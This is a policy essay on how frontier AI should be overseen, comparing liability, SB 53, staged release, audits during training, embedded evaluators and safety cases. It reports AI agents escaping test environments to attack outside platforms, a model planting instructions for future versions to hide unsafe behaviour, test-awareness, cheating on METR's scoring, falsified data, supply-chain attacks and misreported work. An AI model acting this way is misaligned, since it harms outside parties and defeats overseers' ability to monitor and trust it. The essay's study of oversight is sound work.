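**The chance of escaping a lawsuit** also favours regulation, and for a wider range of harms. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. If they do, they must show that the developer is responsible for what a criminal did with its product. Harm that arises from many AI agents interacting would be harder still to trace to one company. A court could compensate by raising damages. If developers pay for only one harm in four, the damages would be multiplied by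 four under the approach in *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008). But a $10 billion harm would then lead to a $40 billion bill, which the developer may be unable to pay.

Some proposals would further reduce the chance of a successful suit. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who join a private oversight scheme be protected from tort claims (civil claims for compensation for harm) over users' misuse of their models. Ball thinks tort law handles misuse badly, and he may be right, but anyone who accepts his proposal can no longer count on lawsuits to discipline these developers for misuse.

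Administrative cost gives liability a slight advantage. A liability system costs money only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. But lawsuits are expensive when they happen. By the estimates Shavell cites, the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. There are also only a few frontier developers, so a regulator would not need many inspectors. Either cost is small compared with a harm of several billion dollars.

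Together, the conditions support liability for harms that victims can trace and developers can afford, and regulation for catastrophes. Shavell usually preferred to combine them, with a minimum standard for every firm and liability for any harm that still occurs. The standard can then be lower than regulation alone would require, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms above it. But liability adds nothing to the standard if firms are very unlikely to pay for the harm. A developer that helped cause a pandemic would be in roughly that position.

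The market also disciplines developers, with a similar limit. Customers can leave if a chatbot gives them bad advice, but a chatbot that helps a criminal attack a hospital harms people who never bought anything from the developer. Trout finds much less need for intervention when an accident harms customers than when it harms outsiders. For catastrophes, he suggests compulsory insurance through a specialised insurer, ideally one that the major developers own jointly. Such an insurer would want to inspect a developer before covering it, so his proposal would reintroduce private inspection, possibly before release.

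### California's SB 53

California has tried harder than most governments to learn from models in use before regulating them strictly. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Critics of the bill disliked its new liability for harm, its requirement that developers be able to shut models down, and its identity checks on cloud customers. The veto led to a year of rethinking, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). The experts Newsom convened recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and in September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53.

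*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published that November, explains the reasoning behind it as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence now that legislators can use to write better rules later.

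The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes a law that covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Before they deploy a new or substantially changed model, they must publish a report on its abilities, limits and safety assessments, but they do not need anyone's permission to deploy it.

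Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. These include unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

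The state can check little of this. Officials can compare a company's reports with its published framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each false statement or missing report. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Employees who report dangers have legal protection against retaliation. But as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

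Singer, Ziosi and colleagues rate the law more highly because it lets government bodies test companies' claims about risk, but they also want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Much of the verification is still to come. For now, SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information and penalizes them for lying.

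SB 53 also does not create the liability that supporters of staged release rely on. Victims cannot sue a company for breaking the law, although they can still bring ordinary claims for harm. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* criticised the experts' report for leaving out liability and predicted that the omission would stall liability bills until at least 2026.

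A year later, in September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. AB 1405 will require auditors who check compliance with state AI law to register. SB 813 lets the state give credentials to independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire either, but an audit can reduce their legal liability, which gives them a reason to get one. A lenient audit could therefore also protect a careless company from lawsuits.

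According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom recommended on 18 November 2026 that California set baseline standards, that companies undergo independent testing through training, development and deployment, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. He was responding to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

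A supporter of SB 53 could say the plan worked, because California waited for evidence and then proposed stricter rules. That argument holds only if the state learned about a good share of those incidents from companies' mandatory reports rather than from the news. The outcome is also weak support for this position, because the evidence led the governor to propose independent testing at every stage.

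### The developer as judge

The obvious objection to staged release is that the developer both designs the stages and judges the results. OpenAI decided when to release each version of GPT-2 and which of Astra's functions to withhold, and Anthropic chose the partners for Mythos Preview. A company that has spent heavily on a model and has rivals close behind will be tempted to read an unclear result favourably. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said nobody can expect the industry to "grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

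Supporters can answer that the developer loses some control over the evidence once outsiders have the model. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers were free to reach conclusions about GPT-2 that OpenAI would not have liked. Commercial partners are less independent, because they want to keep their early access and may prefer to report a fault quietly.

A better answer would be to settle the terms of each stage in advance. Before a limited release, the developer could publish which results would stop it from expanding the release, such as a certain rate of successful jailbreaks by outside testers. At the end of the stage, an auditor could check whether the developer had met those terms. California already has some of the rules this would need. SB 53 penalises false statements about compliance with a published framework. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, and from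 assigning to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months.

With these additions, staged release starts to resemble the approval system its supporters wanted to avoid. The two still differ when the evidence is unclear. Pre-release approval then keeps the model away from the public, whereas under staged release some people already have it, and the developer will normally widen access unless someone finds a reason to stop.

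It is reasonable to continue the release when the risk is bad medical advice, because users will notice the fault and the developer can correct it. Continuing is much harder to justify when the risk is help with biological weapons. A developer that starts with trusted partners has picked the people least likely to try to build such a weapon, so a first stage without incidents is almost no evidence of what will happen in the next.

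## The case for auditing during training and internal use

An audit just before release can protect customers and the people those customers might harm, but it comes too late to prevent anything that goes wrong while only the developer has the model. Supporters of earlier audits argue that some of the worst outcomes could happen in this period.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sets out the argument in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The essay notes that manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to the buyer, whereas merely owning a powerful AI model or using it in private can endanger outsiders. METR compares this risk with that of research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security starts long before deployment.

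METR describes three dangers. Thieves could steal the model's weights, and employees could secretly misuse the model. The model could also pursue goals its developer never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, and this could happen during training.

The risk of theft is particularly hard to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model from customers or stop its employees from using it, but the weights still exist after a training run is halted, and someone may steal them. Anyone who supports approval before release because some harm is irreversible should therefore also care about what happens when training ends, which may be months before release.

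METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast what their next model will be able to do, and to avoid building one that their safeguards could not handle. It also asks for better security, monitoring of internal use, published policies, scrutiny by independent experts and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It accepts that testing before release is probably necessary too.

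David Janků's essay for the Centre for Future Generations, *Why we should regulate AI before development*, goes further. Janků wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build, and to require safety guarantees before development begins. His proposal is close to the licence to develop that Anderljung and colleagues considered.

Much of his evidence concerns faults that appear after deployment, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening its users. He also cites research in which further training removed a model's safeguards, possibly for as little as $200. These cases show that tests before release miss problems, but they support monitoring after release as much as rules before development. His better argument is that developers may build deliberately dangerous models to study safety methods, much as virologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. A company would probably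 never release such a model, so a release audit would never examine it, but someone could still steal it.

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a guarantee under Janků's proposal would have to rest on forecasts. A regulator with poor forecasts might allow almost everything or forbid almost everything. METR's proposal also uses forecasts, but developers would check them by testing the model after training it.

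Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models that only its employees use. They worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a chatbot is safe for customers but wrongly conclude that the company's internal agents are safe too. They propose periodic reviews, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automated monitoring between reviews.

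### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. For example, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
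| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through black-box access, some internal information, and key staff | Undisclosed models or training runs; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months | Parts of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions and computing power, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
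| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with authority to investigate any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and short-notice visits by several audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

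In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They wanted the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and expected it to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought that with significant investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They reserved AAL-4 for the highest stakes, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. They described their cost estimates as very uncertain.

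At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it. After three weeks of testing, the auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's own tests and check that it followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch major training runs and deployments as they happened.

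The recommended baseline is too weak for the dangers that METR describes. An AAL-1 audit focuses on one system and reveals little about how the company treats its other models, including those it uses internally. AAL-2 extends to wider company practices, but the auditor could still miss a training run the company had not disclosed. AAL-3 is the first level at which an auditor could expect to find most hidden training runs, and it is not yet feasible.

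### The incidents of 2026

Some evidence about internal use was available before the summer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without the company's permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

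In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cyber abilities. In an investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

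The agents were in an internal test, and no customer was using them. A rule tied to release might have required such a test, but it would not necessarily have made anyone check first that the agents could not escape. To prevent the attack, an auditor would have had to inspect the test environment before the test began.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models was internal, so a release audit would not have covered it. A release audit of the other two, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, could have helped prevent the breaches only if it was completed before the tests. Even then, it might have missed the problem if the auditor had examined only the models and not how Anthropic tested them.

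A later incident at OpenAI provides the clearest case for auditing during training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. An audit before release would have come too late, because the model was still being trained. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An auditor who saw only the finished model might never learn of those instructions.

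California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Even without that allegation, the incidents that the companies themselves have described show that models can cause harm before release. None of those incidents involved stolen weights or an employee secretly misusing a model, so they are not evidence for METR's other two worries.

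### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei pledged on 12 September to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, with access like that of employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and internal use instead of waiting for its release.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

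METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR and METR has only the powers Anthropic agreed to give it.

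The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. An audit tied to release could easily leave out this kind of question. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where they might have disagreed with it.

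OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The initial work covers models during training and internal use, as METR had wanted, but the terms are narrower than Anthropic's.

Apollo Research studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

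A second group, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, will start a six-week pilot in early December to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about those models, which a release audit would also leave out. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

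METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The fourth group, Goodfire, will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

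Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes another critic, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo, for example, must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

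A dispute in October makes the limits on conversation matter more. OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

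METR's access at Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2, although its first assessment was short. Transluce's six weeks are typical of AAL-1, but Transluce will also see some AAL-2 material, such as safety documentation. AAL-3 requires the authority to examine any system or decision, and neither organization has anything close to that.

### Safety cases before training continues

An embedded evaluator can report a problem, and a company can also make its own training conditional on evidence of safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI developers, mainly for internal deployment.

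Suppose a developer claims that agents in a training run cannot reach the internet. Its safety case would divide this into smaller claims, perhaps that the network has no outside connection and that a monitor would stop any agent that found one. The developer would give evidence for each, such as the results of attempts to break out. A reviewer could reject the whole argument by showing that one necessary claim was false. A list of test scores is harder to challenge in this way, because nobody has stated what the scores are supposed to show.

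OpenAI took up the idea after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because engineers cannot yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

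The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that cover three areas. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are taking a test. They should attack their own test environments to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also monitor agents live and pause a run automatically if something looks dangerous. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow them completely and still give its employees an unsafe model.

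By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. It also monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. These changes address the kind of failure that occurred in July, but OpenAI still judges its own safety cases.

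Outside rules do not fully cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with California and EU law, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. This would bring the check forward to training, but InfoCom notes that they left open how anyone would enforce it and what role governments would have. They want to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect some improvements, such as those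 from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because the figures come from its internal code. A company could therefore misreport its model as just below a threshold, by mistake or on purpose, without outsiders knowing.

### Secrets, security and speed

Trade secrets have been the main obstacle. According to NDTV, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies' worry is reasonable, because information about how they train a model may be both valuable to a rival and necessary for judging the model's risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors could then publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in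 some cases, a regulator.

METR's November assessment shows that redaction protects secrets but withholds much of what readers need to judge the conclusions. This would be less of a problem if a public body read the unredacted version and could say whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Sending Transluce's full findings to a committee of OpenAI's foundation is a weaker substitute, because outsiders who distrust OpenAI have little reason to rely on its board.

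A separate objection is that an audit meant to reduce the risk of theft could increase it, because thieves could target anyone who can read the source code or weights. The present arrangements deal with this fairly well. METR's team uses Anthropic's computers and cannot see the architecture, and OpenAI screens Transluce's staff before they start. But a company could use screening to keep out a good evaluator who had criticised it. The objection will be harder to answer at AAL-3, where many subcontractors would need deep access for years, since access that helps an auditor find more could also be more useful to a thief.

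Early audits could also slow research, and the delay would cost developers more than the audit fees. Even at $5 million a year, an AAL-3 audit would cost 1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million. The length of the delay depends on the type of check. An evaluator who reads logs while training continues need not delay anything, but a rule that stops training until a safety case is accepted can leave expensive computers idle. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. It also complains that it paused training without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards. Common standards would remove some of the disadvantage of pausing when rivals might not.

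The checks that delay companies least also give outsiders the least protection. Embedded evaluators can examine and publish, but the companies have not announced that they can stop a training run. As a compromise, evaluators could review each safety case while the developer prepares the run, and the developer would delay training only if they found a serious flaw. This would cause little delay when the evidence was good. The developer would also have to accept an outsider's decision before the model had earned any money, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered to do.

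## How much an audit before release can reveal

All three positions depend on how well early tests predict what a model will do later. Approval before release needs tests that find the main dangers, whereas staged release is more attractive if tests miss many of them. Auditors who start during training rely less on a final test, but they have to judge a model that is still changing.

Two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, show how much an audit's findings can depend on the test. In OpenAI's own test, the model attempted very hard hacking challenges in which it had to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI planted a second copy of the text on nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest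 reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

UK AISI also gave Astra difficult hacking challenges, but simulated a situation in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra went outside the challenge and took malicious actions, including supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use. An auditor who had only OpenAI's result could have reported that Astra stayed within bounds.

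### Test conditions and real use

When AISI reworded its instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, the behaviour fell to 2 runs in 500. A tester who started with the stricter wording would have seen almost none of it. Real users give both loose and careful instructions, and a tester cannot know the proportion of each before people have used the model.

OpenAI tries to narrow this gap by replaying real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete that turn with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

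The simulation was fairly convincing. When OpenAI asked an AI judge to pick the real run from a pair, the judge chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. But OpenAI's staff probably work differently from the public, and OpenAI treats the results mainly as a signal about internal use.

### Four days to test a model

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, five business days to test Astra before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment to fit. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a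 public release.

More computers cannot always make up for a short audit. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve AISI's hardest hacking test. SecureBio's four business days spanned six calendar days. In that time, a tester could run many copies of such a test at once but only about three in succession, which leaves few chances to learn from one run and improve the next.

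Auditors' access also varies. Apollo Research tested a near-final Astra for three days. For two of those days, it had high-volume access to a version that let it read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Apollo had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

METR got Sol's raw chain of thought and a version of the model without guardrails, but under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2026) explained that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants the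 law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### Models that recognise a test

A law could give testers more time, but it could not stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI found that models covertly broke rules less often when their reasoning showed they had detected a test. A model could therefore behave well in a test because it has detected the test.

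At one high reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting. Astra behaved well in the same tests. In a simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs would probably have missed the fault in Astra. Apollo still concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model showed high awareness of being evaluated and the test was short.

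A low rate of awareness would not settle the matter either. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing so. Transluce met the same difficulty in August, when it kept the tasks constant and varied who seemed to be asking. Models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the average effect was small, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, said that newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the person.

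Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it knew that no real system was at stake, the 12% figure overstates the danger. But such a model can still do damage if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they went beyond what they were allowed to do.

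### The product after the audit

Even an accurate result applies only to the system the auditor examined. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks such as email and purchases, using ambiguous instructions designed to cause mistakes. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should ask the user for approval. With the policy, the share of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%.

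The policy is the default for users, so an auditor who tested only the bare model would have overestimated the risk to them. An audit done only with the policy could underestimate the risk of an agent that a business built without it. The policy mattered much less for Astra, whose overall rate was 3.4% without it and 3.0% with it, so auditors cannot assume that a safeguard will have the same effect on different models.

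Developers also add whole products after release. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An auditor who finished before the release could not have observed how people use them. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a deployed system often combines several models with data pipelines and outside services, and that it can fail because of how those parts fit together even when each model passes its own test.

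### A pass mark for GPT-5.6 Sol

A rule that requires approval needs a way to decide what counts as passing, and METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how hard that can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

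Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests that METR would use to mark its work. The estimate therefore depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under an imagined limit of 50 hours |
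|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail, but with no confidence |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Fail |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its usual method may understate Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting every cheat as a success probably overstates it, because finding a hidden answer takes different skills from doing weeks of programming. Which error matters more depends on the purpose of the limit. Breaking into the marking system is relevant evidence for a limit on hacking ability, but weaker evidence for a limit on the ability to automate research.

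METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A developer that chose the wording could therefore change whether a model passes without changing the model itself. A regulator would need to set the prompts and scoring before anyone saw the results, and specify what happens when a measurement fails. Under strict approval, an inconclusive result would presumably keep the model off the market.

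The release went ahead. METR judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, likewise placed the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both judgements may be right, but neither is the objective pass that a licensing law would seem to provide.

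### What early tests caught

Tests before release have also found serious problems, and the clearest effect on a release came from a developer's own tests. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal testing found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

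The fault may be connected to an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up, but sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it work past obstacles. Someone testing only capability might have counted the change as progress.

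OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The episode is good evidence that tests before release can change a decision. It is weaker evidence for relying on developers, because OpenAI both ran the tests and set the standard for passing them, and a company in more financial trouble might have set a lower standard.

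Internal tests had already changed the terms of an earlier release. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model reached the critical level and decided to withhold its strongest cyber functions from the public.

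AISI's tests were independent of the developer, but they had less visible effect on releases. Its supply-chain test drew on cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. AISI had itself come across unsanctioned behaviour by agents during a routine comparison of two practice networks, across seven models and 122 runs. AISI's own account of the Astra test, published on 28 September (AISI, 2026), used a different count from the system card's. By that count, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

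Some of the details are as useful as the rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer could act on that finding by, for example, ensuring that no automatic message can authorise a risky action.

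OpenAI knew AISI's main findings when it released Astra, because it published them in the system card. AISI had switched off the filters that are meant to block cyberattacks, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the public version was safer. The findings therefore seem not to have changed OpenAI's decision to release, although they showed how much Astra's safety depended on those filters.

AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had a similar outcome. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

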